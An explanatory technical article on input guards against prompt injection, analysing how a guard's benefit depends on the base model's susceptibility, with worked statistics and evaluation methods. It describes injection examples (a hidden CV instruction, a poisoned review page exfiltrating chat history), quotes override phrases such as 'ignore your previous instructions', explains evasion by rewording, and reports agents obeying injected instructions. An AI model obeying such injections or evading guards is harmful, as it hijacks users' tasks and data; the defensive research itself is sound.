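# Input guards against prompt injection: how their benefit depends on the model behind them

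## What input guards do and what baseline susceptibility means

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack works because the application pastes outside text after the developer's prompt, such as a request to summarise a passage, and nothing in the combined string reliably separates instructions from the text to be processed. An input guard is a separate component that inspects text before the model reads it and passes, blocks or cleans it. The model behind the guard, which does the user's task, is the base model.

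Models differ greatly in how easily an injection takes them over, so the same guard helps some much more than others. Suppose a company puts the same filter in front of two models, one that obeys 80 of every 100 injected instructions and one that obeys 1. The filter flags the same 90 of those 100 texts in both cases, because its verdict depends on the text alone. It prevents at least 70 hijackings of the first model but at most one of the second, and it mistakenly flags the same harmless emails for both. Both ends of this range are realistic. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of 80% on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported a low of 0.5% among 13 models in a public attack competition, though the two studies used very different attacks.

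### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the attack with a summarising tool. The text to summarise is the Declaration of Independence, followed by a request to ignore the previous instruction and output the word "Injected." A hijacked model prints that word instead of a summary. If the request arrives in the user's own message, the injection is direct.

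An indirect injection sits in content that the model reads while doing the task, such as a web page or a tool's output, and the user may never see it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model for a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The candidate's CV contains an instruction, perhaps in white type on a white page, to call this candidate the best fit for the position. An injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can call tools and act, because the injected instruction can then be to send an email or make a payment.

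Jacob and colleagues treat ordinary chatbot traffic as free of injections, reasoning that users are unlikely to attack themselves. That seems right for a bare chatbot but less convincing for a shop's support bot, where the customer and the shop may want different things.

A jailbreak is instead meant to get a model to break its own rules, for instance by writing something that its safety training should make it refuse. Praising a job candidate breaks no such rule, so a model with excellent safety training may still write the praise. The two attacks can share wording, such as "ignore your previous instructions", and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) groups them as cases where a lower-priority instruction overrides a higher-priority one. But a detector that catches jailbreaks well can easily miss an injection that reads like a polite request, so results on one attack are weak evidence about the other.

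### How guards reach a verdict

The guards that need the least computing power are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. It takes in up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and labels the text "benign" or "malicious". For longer documents, Meta advises developers to split the text into segments and scan them in parallel. A text counts as malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would be harmful or likely to work.

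The previous version of Prompt Guard also had an "injection" label, for text that might lead a model to follow unintended instructions. Meta dropped the label because it found the objective too broad to be useful. As a result, an embedded instruction without override language falls largely outside the classifier's stated scope.

Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* is a similar classifier that labels harmless text 0 and injections 1. It handles only English and does not detect jailbreaks. Protect AI also advises against running it on system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) because it raises false alarms on them, likely because they consist of instructions.

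A general-purpose language model can do the same job with a suitable prompt. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) prompts an off-the-shelf model to detect whether a piece of data contains an injected instruction and, if so, to copy it out. Software then finds the copied words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The model can also use the user's task as context, which helps when an instruction looks harmless but is unrelated to that task.

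In this work, 55% of the attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running on GPT-4.1, but the same model missed only 0.13% of the contaminated samples when used as the detector. The comparison used four well-known attack templates, so the miss rate is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle an inventive attacker. Still, the results suggest that recognising an injection when asked about it is a different and easier task than resisting one in the middle of other work.

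A guard can also compare text with known attack phrases. ChannelGuard, the system of Hossain and colleagues, holds a list of 20 such phrases. A small encoder turns each phrase, and each sentence of the incoming text, into a vector that represents its meaning, and the guard computes

$$\text{risk}(t)=\max_{s,\,b}\ \cos\big(e(s),e(b)\big),$$

where *s* runs over the sentences of the text *t*, *b* over the listed phrases, and *e* is the encoder. The score is thus the closest match between any sentence and any phrase. Scoring sentence by sentence stops an attacker from burying one bad line in a long harmless passage. At 0.60 or above the guard blocks the text, between 0.42 and 0.60 it keeps only the first two sentences, and below that it lets everything through. An attacker who finds other words for the same instruction can get past it, as the developers of ChannelGuard themselves showed.

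DataFilter, the system of Wang and colleagues, returns the untrusted data with the injected part removed instead of giving a verdict. It is a language model fine-tuned to do this using both the data and the trusted prompt. The filter needs the user's prompt because only the task shows which instructions are legitimate content. For example, one of the standard test environments for agents contains an email with a to-do list for the week, which a filter that deleted every instruction would destroy.

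### Where a guard sits and what happens on a flag

Injected text can enter at several points, and a guard protects only the points where a developer has placed it. ChannelGuard has gates at six places in a system of cooperating models, including the user's message, tool outputs and reads from stored memory. A guard on the user's message alone would never check the recruiter's CV if the agent fetched it from a mailbox. Jacob and colleagues also distinguish guards run by the application's developer from guards run by the model's provider for all its customers. The provider's task is harder because its guard must also avoid flagging an enormous volume of ordinary chat.

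Guards also differ in what they do after flagging an input. The detector in PromptShield blocks the whole query and triggers a refusal. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's guardrail system using the example of a travel-planning agent that opens a poisoned review site. If Prompt Guard 2 flags the page, the system drops it from the agent's context and the agent continues. PromptArmor and DataFilter remove only the offending passage. All of these can stop the attack, but a refusal also stops the user's task, so a false positive disrupts the user's work more under some designs than under others.

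### Defences that are not input guards

Studies often test guards alongside several other defences that lower attack success. A hardened prompt includes an explicit warning to ignore instructions found in data. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can identify it. Both depend on the base model, because the injected text still reaches it and the defence succeeds only if the model acts on the warning or the marking.

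In *INFUSE*, a benchmark of agents that use the command line, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that explicit anti-injection instructions cut average attack success across five models from 58.2% to 14.3% on a deliberately difficult subset of tasks. This drop reflects a change in how the models themselves behaved, so it isn't evidence of what a filter in front of them would do.

Other defences act later. A rule-based check on actions can block an agent from contacting an unknown server, regardless of what text prompted the attempt. Besides Prompt Guard 2, LlamaFirewall includes a scanner for insecure patterns in generated code and a larger model that audits the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has shifted. In the travel example, if Prompt Guard 2 misses the poisoned page, the audit may still stop the agent before it sends the user's chat history to the attacker. Results for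 the combined defences therefore do not show how much the input guard contributed.

### Attack success, baseline and detection

The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on how the study defines success. Nguyen and colleagues scored each run twice, once with a language model that read the record of the run and once with automatic checks for concrete traces such as stolen files or altered credentials. For GPT-5.4, the ASR was 12.6% according to the language model and 19.6% according to the automatic checks.

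Baseline susceptibility, written *a*, is the base model's ASR on a stated set of attacks with no guard in place. A guard's detection rate, *d*, is the share of all attacks in a set that it flags, including attacks that would have failed anyway. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

The last two rise and fall together, because a classifier gives each text a score and the operator chooses the score at which to raise an alarm. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 detects 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, on a private set of English jailbreaks. Jacob and colleagues' detector catches 65.3% of their own set of injections at a false positive rate of 0.1%. We can't rank the detectors from these results, because both the data and the thresholds differ. Neither result measures how many of the detected attacks would have worked on a particular model, and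 the guard's benefit depends on that as well as on *d*.

A model's baseline susceptibility varies from test to test. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, followed 77% of the direct injections and none of the injections hidden in tool outputs, with 30 runs of each. In INFUSE, the same model's ASR was 22%. A guard could have prevented many successful direct attacks in Hossain and colleagues' tests, but there were no successful tool-output attacks for it to prevent.

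Susceptibility also depends on the task and on the harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. The 58.2% undefended rate on INFUSE's difficult subset comes from tasks that Nguyen and colleagues chose because agents were most vulnerable there. The average over the full benchmark and all 19 models was 19.6%. When the researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding harnesses, only 102 succeeded again. That drop is large, though some of it would probably appear on any rerun, since every case had been picked for having succeeded once.

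Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in INFUSE under the model judge, at 3.2%, because a cost cap cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of robustness.

A baseline also depends on the number of attempts. The 55% baseline in PromptArmor counts an attacker's goal as achieved if any one of four attacks works, so it is at least as high as the rate for the best single attack. Even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a serious risk. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attackers learn from their failures. A baseline can therefore be interpreted only alongside the model, the task and its setting, the attack set and the number of attempts.

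### Why base models differ

Part of the difference comes from training. Developers can teach a model an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and text from tools. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between such sources, with new attacks generated during training. This raised the model's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, which cover more than prompt injection. The trained model also reached the ceiling of an internal test of injections against agents, but that test was static (its attacks were fixed in advance), so it doesn't show how the model fares against an attacker who adapts.

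Adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns, is a closely related method. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that adversarial training can improve robustness without harming the model's general capabilities.

General capability is a much poorer guide to a model's susceptibility. The Gemini report warns that more capable models are not necessarily more secure, and Dziemian and colleagues concluded from over 271,000 attack attempts that model family and training method determined robustness more than raw capability did. In INFUSE, the correlation between attack success rate (ASR) and scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning was only −0.28 across 16 models, excluding GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 had an ASR of 26.3%, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

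Nguyen and colleagues' reading of the GPT-5 runs suggests a plausible reason. In their reading, the model often mistook injected instructions for legitimate steps of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs. An attack on an agent succeeds only if the model is competent enough to carry out the injected instructions, so some low baselines may reflect a lack of competence more than resistance. A developer who replaces a weak model with a stronger one could therefore find that more attacks would succeed without the guard.

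## Theory: how a guard's benefit depends on the model behind it

The simplest guard to analyse either blocks a text or passes it on unchanged. An attack on a guarded model then has to clear two hurdles: it must be one that works on the bare model, and the guard must let it through. Let *a* be the model's baseline susceptibility. Let *c* be the guard's catch rate on successful attacks, meaning the share it blocks of the attacks that would have worked on the bare model. A fraction 1 − *c* of those attacks survives, so

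$$\text{ASR with the guard}=a(1-c).$$

The absolute reduction is *a* − *a*(1 − *c*) = *ac*, and dividing by *a* gives a relative reduction of *c*. For example, if *a* = 80% and *c* = 90%, attack success falls from 80% to 8%, an absolute reduction of 72 points and a relative reduction of 90%.

This calculation excludes attacks that the model resists on its own, although they count towards the guard's detection rate, *d*. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, also separate injected inputs that breach the model from those that it withstands. They calculate defended attack success as the number of breaching inputs that get past the defence, divided by the total number of attacks. They count blocked harmless injections against the defence, because the model would have completed the user's task anyway.

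The formula counts every blocked attack as a failure. That is usually fair, but an attacker who wants a document to go unread succeeds when the guard blocks it. When a guard cleans the text, part of an injection may survive, so researchers can find *c* only by giving the cleaned text to the model.

### Equal benefit on which scale?

Suppose a guard catches 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whichever model it protects. Adding it lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 8% on one model and from 2% to 0.2% on another. The relative reduction is 90% for both, but the absolute reduction is 72 percentage points for the first model and 1.8 for the second.

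Medical statisticians know this ambiguity well. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009) describes a constant relative effect as the generally accepted assumption in medical practice. Under that assumption, a treatment's absolute benefit is proportional to the patient's baseline risk. *Absolute vs. relative effects* (Andersen, 2021) points out that when subgroups start from different baselines, the choice of scale affects whether a treatment seems to work better in one of them. Andersen examined 100 trials with subgroup analyses in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 28 with a yes-or-no primary outcome, 17 compared subgroups on a relative scale, nine on an absolute scale and one on both.

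For a developer deciding whether to add a guard, the absolute reduction is the more useful figure, along with the expected number of attacks. If the model with the 2% baseline faces 10,000 injections a day, a guard that lowers the rate by 1.8 points prevents 180 hijackings a day. If the model faces ten a day, the same guard prevents about one hijacking every five or six days.

### Why the catch rate changes with the model

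A guard that reads only the text detects the same share of attacks whichever model it protects. But the share it catches of attacks that would otherwise succeed can vary, because different attacks succeed on different models.

In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, 90 are crude and 10 are subtle. The guard catches 90% of the crude attacks and 10% of the subtle ones. Without the guard, 72 crude attacks and 8 subtle ones succeed against a weak model, while only 2 attacks, both subtle, succeed against a strong model.

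| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Crude attacks that succeed without the guard | 72 | 0 |
| Subtle attacks that succeed without the guard | 8 | 2 |
| Crude attacks that succeed with the guard | 7.2 | 0 |
| Subtle attacks that succeed with the guard | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| ASR without the guard | 80% | 2% |
| ASR with the guard | 14.4% | 1.8% |
| Catch rate on successful attacks, *c* | 82% | 10% |

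The guard flags 81 crude attacks and 1 subtle one, so its detection rate is 82% for both models. On the weak model, *c* is also 82%, because 80% of each kind of attack succeed, which leaves the mix of crude and subtle attacks unchanged. The strong model already resists every crude attack, the kind the guard is good at catching. Its baseline attack success rate is 40 times lower than the weak model's, but the guard's absolute reduction is more than 300 times smaller, at 0.2 points compared with 65.6.

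Real guards can be this uneven across types of attack. The phrase-matching guard built by Hossain and colleagues, placed in front of Qwen3-4B, cut the success rate of direct injections from 80% to 3.3%, but that of reworded attacks only from 63.3% to 60%.

A general formula covers any mix of attacks. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the model obeys attack *x*, and *g*(*x*) the probability that the guard flags it. Their averages over the attack set are *a* and *d*. If the outcomes for the guard and the model are independent on any one given attack, the share of attacks that would have worked and that the guard blocks is the average of *s*(*x*)*g*(*x*), which gives

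$$ac=ad+\operatorname{cov}(s,g),\qquad c=d+\frac{\operatorname{cov}(s,g)}{a}.$$

The covariance is positive when the guard tends to flag the attacks the model would obey, and negative when it tends to flag those the model would resist. Because the formula divides the covariance by *a*, even a small covariance can make *c* differ greatly from *d* when the baseline is low. In the example, if the guard's detections had been uncorrelated with the strong model's failures, the guard would have cut attack success from 2% to 0.36%. The actual rate was 1.8%, five times as high.

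*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) already applied an equation of the same form to two intrusion detectors on a computer network. The probability that both miss an attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their chances of missing each attack. A base model that resists some injections corresponds to one of the detectors.

A guard and the model behind it should tend to fail on the same attacks. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) studies procedures for finding software faults, some of which are harder to find than others. Even if two procedures miss any particular fault independently, a miss by one suggests that the fault is hard to find, which makes a miss by the other more likely. The paper proves that when the same procedure is applied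 twice, the chance that both runs miss a fault is at least the product of their miss rates, and is higher unless every fault is equally hard to find. A guard and a base model trained on the same published attacks would probably tend to miss the same attacks for this reason, though with less overlap than two runs of a single procedure.

A guard can still help when its failures are correlated with the model's. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) notes that, in stacks of jailbreak defences, a second layer reduces attack success whenever it blocks anything that gets past the first. Correlation only makes the gain smaller than it would be if the layers failed independently.

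Littlewood and colleagues showed that two procedures can also miss the same fault less often than independent procedures would, if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for designs that make each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others.

Suppose a developer replaces the guard in the example with one that catches 10% of crude attacks and 90% of subtle ones. Its detection rate is only 18%. On the weak model, it cuts attack success from 80% to 65.6%, so *c* is 18%. On the strong model, it cuts attack success from 2% to 0.2%, so *c* is 90%. A guard that caught only the attacks that succeed against the strong model would cut attack success on that model to zero.

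The weak model still has the larger absolute reduction from this replacement, 14.4 points against 1.8. With any guard, this order can reverse only if some attacks work on the strong model but not on the weak one, for instance because they ask for something the weak model can't do.

A developer who picks a guard by its overall detection rate could therefore pick the wrong one for a strong model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar problem with gates that check an agent's proposed actions rather than its inputs. Extra rules for cloud services cut a rule-based gate's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the additional dangerous actions it caught were all ones that panels of three language-model judges already caught.

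Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors by type of attack instead of by one average. If the guard is about equally likely to catch every attack of a given type, the covariance within that type is close to zero. The developer can then multiply the guard's miss rate by the model's susceptibility within each type and add up the results, as in the table above.

### What the detection rate alone can establish

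Finding *c* requires running the attacks on the bare model and checking which of the successful ones the guard flags. Often only *a* and *d* are available. If they come from the same set of attacks, they limit the absolute reduction to a range:

$$\max(0,\;a+d-1)\;\le\;ac\;\le\;\min(a,\;d).$$

The upper limit holds because the guard can't prevent more successful attacks than there would be without it, or more attacks than it flags. The lower limit is the worst case, in which the guard misses a share 1 − *d* of all attacks and all of those succeed against the model. The guard then blocks only the remaining successful attacks, a share of *a* − (1 − *d*), or none if that number is negative.

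A guard that detects 90% of attacks lowers the attack success rate of a model with an 80% baseline by between 70 and 80 points. It therefore stops at least seven-eighths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whatever the overlap. For a model with a 2% baseline, the reduction is between 0 and 2 points. The guard might stop all of the attacks that would otherwise succeed or none of them, so its detection rate doesn't constrain *c*.

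The lower limit is zero when the model's baseline is no higher than the guard's miss rate, because all of the successful attacks could then be among the misses. To guarantee that attack success at least halves, a guard needs a detection rate of at least 1 − *a*/2. That is 60% for the model with the 80% baseline, 99% for the model with the 2% baseline, and 99.75% for a baseline of 0.5%. As models improve, ordinary detection results become less informative about how much protection the guard adds.

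Detection rates for each type of attack can narrow the range. The guard that specialises in subtle attacks detects only 18% of attacks overall, and judging by that rate alone, it might stop none of the attacks that succeed against the strong model. But it misses only 1 of the 10 subtle attacks, and only subtle attacks succeed against the strong model. At most 1 of the 2 attacks that succeed without the guard can therefore get through, so the guard at least halves the attack success rate.

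This analysis holds only if *a* and *d* come from the same attack set, so a developer can't combine Prompt Guard 2's detection rate on jailbreaks with a model's attack success rate on an agent benchmark.

### Defences that change the model's behaviour

Hardened prompts and spotlighting work only through the model's own behaviour, and a natural way to describe their effect is a constant shift in the log-odds of obedience. The odds are the probability that the model obeys divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If the defence subtracts a constant *δ*, the new rate *a*′ satisfies

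$$\ln\frac{a'}{1-a'}=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\delta .$$

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) uses this form in simulations that also vary the model's susceptibility. It assumes a shift of 1.5 for a warning in the prompt and 2.3 for the warning and spotlighting together.

A shift of 1.5 multiplies the odds by about 0.22. For a model that obeys half the time, the odds fall from 1 to 0.22, a probability of 18%. The table compares this with a guard that catches 78% of successful attacks for every model.

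| Baseline | With the guard | Absolute reduction | With the log-odds shift | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 22% | 76 points | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 11% | 39 points | 18% | 32 points |
| 2% | 0.44% | 1.6 points | 0.45% | 1.5 points |

The guard's absolute benefit keeps growing with the baseline, because a blocked text can't affect the model, however likely the model was to obey it. A warning leaves the injection in the model's input, so it changes few outcomes when the model is almost certain to obey, and it has few to change when the model almost never obeys. If the warning lowers the log-odds of obeying by 1.5, the absolute gain is largest at a baseline of 68%, where it is about 36 points.

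*A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* describes the same behaviour in medicine, where a constant effect on the log-odds changes the probability a lot in the middle of the range and hardly at all at the extremes. Wang, Boissel and Nony proposed a model of treatment in which patients at moderate risk benefit the most.

The two kinds of defence are almost indistinguishable at a baseline of 2%, because small odds and small probabilities are nearly equal. Testing only strong models could therefore make a warning and a guard look equally effective, even though the guard would help a weak model far more than the warning would.

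The log-odds model is only an approximation, and Aljumaily and colleagues found that their own version of it failed when they tested it on a real language model. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, a summarising task containing an injected tool call at six levels of supposedly increasing strength. Without a warning, the model obeyed the injection in 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4% of runs at the successive levels. Their simulation had assumed a steady rise. There were only 24 runs per level, and many outputs at the top two levels were not usable tool calls, but the peak at the third level suggests that the levels were different kinds of attack rather than points on a single scale of strength. Adding a warning made no detectable difference, as the injection succeeded in 18 of 144 runs with it and 20 of 144 without it.

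Their later tests, which used complete agent tasks, are also evidence against a constant shift across models. A warning lowered obedience from 67% to 65% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 86% to 55% on Qwen2.5-7B, shifts of about 0.1 and 1.6 in log-odds. The larger model started out more susceptible and responded much more to the warning, perhaps because it follows all instructions better, including the defender's. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a model's baseline alone doesn't determine how much a warning helps.

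### Repeated attempts

So far each attack has had one chance. If an attacker makes *k* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

The guard lowers *p*, but the defender cares about how far it lowers this eventual chance. For example, a guard might cut *p* from 80% to 8% on a weak model and from 0.2% to 0.1% on a strong one.

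| Attempts | Weak model, without → with the guard | Absolute reduction | Strong model, without → with the guard | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% → 8% | 72 points | 0.2% → 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 100% → 57% | 43 points | 2.0% → 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| 100 | 100% → 99.98% | 0.02 points | 18% → 9.5% | 8.6 points |
| 700 | 100% → 100% | 0 points | 75% → 50% | 25 points |

On every single-attempt measure, the guard helps the weak model more than the strong one, with a relative risk reduction of 90% against 50%. But from about 40 attempts, the strong model benefits more. At 100 attempts, the guard roughly halves the strong model's risk of at least one successful attack but barely lowers the weak model's, because an 8% chance per attempt still makes a success nearly certain.

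The guard still slows the attacker down on the weak model. The average number of attempts needed for a first success, 1/*p*, rises from 1.25 to 12.5 on the weak model and from 500 to 1,000 on the strong one. A tenfold delay may help if each attempt costs the attacker money or if the operator bans accounts after a few flagged messages. It does little against an attacker who can send thousands of emails for free.

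*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the same formula but warns that it may not hold for adaptive attacks or targets of unequal difficulty, both of which matter for guards.

Attempts are independent only if the attacker varies them. A classifier with a fixed threshold classifies the same text the same way every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resending blocked text. If the guard passes the text, each resend is another chance against the model alone. Aljumaily and colleagues found that repeated attempts on the unguarded Qwen2.5-1.5B were close to independent. When they put its measured obedience rates into their simulation, an attacker using the most effective kind of wording got the model to obey at least once in ten attempts 99.6% of the time. An attacker who kept sending one such prompt succeeded 93.6% of the time, because some prompts of that kind rarely work.

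Differences between targets can matter far more. Suppose that the strong model's 0.2% is an average over many tasks, and that each attack works 20% of the time in 1% of them and never works in the rest. After 100 attempts per task, the attacker has succeeded in about 1% of tasks, far below the 18% that the formula gives. If a guard blocks 50% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, its benefit now depends on how the blocked attacks are spread across tasks. If it blocks half of them in every vulnerable task, the attacker still succeeds in nearly all of those tasks. If it instead blocks every attack in half of the vulnerable tasks and none in the other half, the attacker succeeds in only 0.5% of all tasks, however many more attempts they make.

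Evidence from jailbreaks suggests that such differences between targets are common. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the probability of success as varying between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests that remain unbroken after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where *α* depends on how many requests are very hard to break. With *α* = 0.4, about 40% of the requests that withstand *N* attempts also withstand ten times as many. If every request had the same probability of success, the unbroken share would shrink exponentially.

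They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random changes to the text was less successful than a rival on the first attempt but ahead by the 15th. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), another study of jailbreaks, found that requests were divided more sharply than a Beta distribution can describe. Some worked on nearly every draw, and many never worked in 100 draws.

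An adaptive attacker creates the opposite problem, because the chance of success can rise with experience. In the crude-and-subtle example, suppose the attacker notices that crude attacks keep failing and sends only subtle ones. The original guard catches 10% of these whichever model is behind it, so it lowers attack success from 80% to 72% on the weak model and from 20% to 18% on the strong one. Changing only the mix of attacks has therefore cut the guard's absolute reduction on the weak model from 65.6 points to 8 and raised it on the strong model from 0.2 points to 2.

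An attacker who optimises the wording is harder to model. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out for jailbreak defences, the prompt that defeats one layer is usually not the prompt that defeats another, so attacking each layer separately doesn't show whether any single prompt gets past both. An injection may need such careful disguise to pass the guard that it no longer works on the model. The guard then adds more protection than its catch rate on ordinary attacks suggests. It adds less if the disguise doesn't weaken the injection. To find out which is true, researchers have to let the attacker optimise against the guard and the model together.

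## How a guard's added benefit is measured

To measure what a guard adds, researchers need to run the same attacks on the same base model with and without the guard. They also need to keep the user's tasks, the system prompt, the tools and the number of attempts the same. An attack counts as successful only if it has the effect the attacker intended, such as sending an email or changing a grade. Repeating the comparison on several models shows how the absolute reduction in attack success rate varies with the success rate without the guard.

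Some evaluations never switch the guard off. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes an earlier defence whose evaluation divided the credit among its stages without disabling any of them. This method can't show what a stage added, because a later stage or the model itself might have stopped the same attack.

If a guard only blocks text, researchers can measure its benefit without running the model again. They record which attacks succeed on the unguarded model, run the guard on the same texts, and count every blocked success as a failure. *You should give me full credits!* (2026) used this method for injections in answers sent to an automatic grader, giving each flagged answer the score it would have had without the attack. As the paper notes, this assumes that the operator can restore the original score perfectly. The method doesn't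 work for a guard that rewrites text, or for an agent that continues after the guard drops a page, because the model then receives input that wasn't in the original run.

Using the same attacks with and without the guard also means testing static attacks. An adaptive attacker would write different texts for the guarded and the unguarded system, so a fair comparison gives attackers the same budget against each. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a challenge in which participants kept revising emails meant to make an assistant send a message, partly makes this comparison. For each model, it counts the submissions that triggered the tool call and, separately, those that also escaped detection. The difference between the two counts is the number of working attacks that the detector stopped. But participants had to evade the detector to win, and if disguising their attacks weakened them, participants might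 have done better against a system with no detector.

### What detector scores leave out

Most published evaluations of guards test the detector alone. For example, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 guardrails on 9,543 harmless prompts and 1,844 malicious ones, mostly jailbreaks.

| Guardrail | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
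| DeBERTa classifier trained for the study | 99.1% | 96.3% | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| Protect AI (v2) | 86.8% | 21.7% | 0.348 | 0.569 |
| Input check modelled on NeMo Guardrails | 67.1% | 84.7% | 0.455 | not given |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the guardrail labels correctly. Recall is the detection rate, *d*. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. AUC is the probability that the guardrail scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text.

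Accuracy is the least helpful of these measures for a developer. Protect AI's classifier is almost 20 points more accurate than the NeMo-style check but catches only about a quarter as many attacks. Since 84% of the test prompts are harmless, a guard that never raised an alarm would be 84% accurate.

None of the four scores involves a base model. A prompt counts as malicious if it comes from a dataset of attacks, whether or not it would work on the model the guard protects. If a strong model resists all but 44 of the 1,844 attacks, the roughly 68 that the DeBERTa classifier misses could include all of those 44 or none of them.

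Some attacks in the set were built for one model. The GCG attack uses an algorithm to search for strings of text that break a model's safety training, and in this study the target was Vicuna-13B. Catching these strings raises a guardrail's score even if the developer's model would ignore them. Zizzo and colleagues recognise that the choice of guardrail depends on the model's own defences, because the guardrail and those defences overlap, but detector scores don't measure how much.

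Some papers use "attack success" to mean only that an attack got past the guard. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the detector labels it harmless and forwards it, and deliberately excludes the downstream model from its scope. *AttackEval* (2026) defines attack success rate as the share of prompts that get past the filter. Both rates equal 1 − *d*, and treating them as hijacking rates would overstate the danger to any model that resists some of the attacks.

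*Confidently Wrong* (2026) supplies the missing step by running indirect injections through two models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The injections worked 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller. Among the attacks that two production detectors missed, 39–44% worked, compared with 37–46% of those they caught. The detectors therefore caught working and failing attacks at about the same rate, so *c* was close to *d*. Both models are easy to hijack, though, and the few attacks that work on a strong model may be much less typical of the whole set.

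Some evidence suggests that detectors can be better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal state, so they are not input guards. Two of them, PIShield and J-Lens, separated failed attacks from harmless text better than they separated successful ones, on both models tested. The paper suggests that an explicit injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to reject, although differences in wording or length might also explain the result. If text-reading guards did the same, *c* would be lower than *d*.

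### Counting the attacks whose outcome changed

When every attack has a result with the guard off and another with it on, McNemar's test can compare them. The test ignores attacks that succeed both times or fail both times, because they carry no information about which condition is safer. It uses only the attacks whose outcome changed. If the guard made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *m* changes, of which *k* went in the less common direction, the exact two-sided p-value is

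$$p=\min\left(1,\;2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^m\right).$$

Suppose 60 of 100 attacks succeed without the guard and 50 succeed with it. If 11 attacks went from success to failure and 1 went from failure to success, the p-value is about 0.006. Comparing 60% with 50% as if they came from separate sets of attacks would give a p-value of about 0.16.

A study needs at least six changes in the guard's favour, with none against, to get below the usual threshold of p = 0.05, because five give p = 0.0625 and six give 0.031. If one attack changes against the guard, the study needs eight in its favour. This requirement is a severe limit when the model is strong. Of 30 attacks on a model with a 10% baseline, about three succeed, so even a perfect guard can change only those three outcomes, which gives p = 0.25. For an 80% chance of seeing at least six changes, a test of a perfect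 guard would need 78 attacks at a 10% baseline and about 790 at 1%.

Replayed verdicts need a different analysis because a guard that only blocks cannot turn a failed attack into a successful one. One blocked success is therefore enough to show that the guard stops some successful attacks, but the share it stops remains uncertain. If the guard catches all three successful attacks, a 95% confidence interval for *c* still runs from 29% to 100%.

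### Low baselines and zero successes

Studies that use different attacks with the guard on and off lose the advantage of pairing. To distinguish two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level), each condition needs roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

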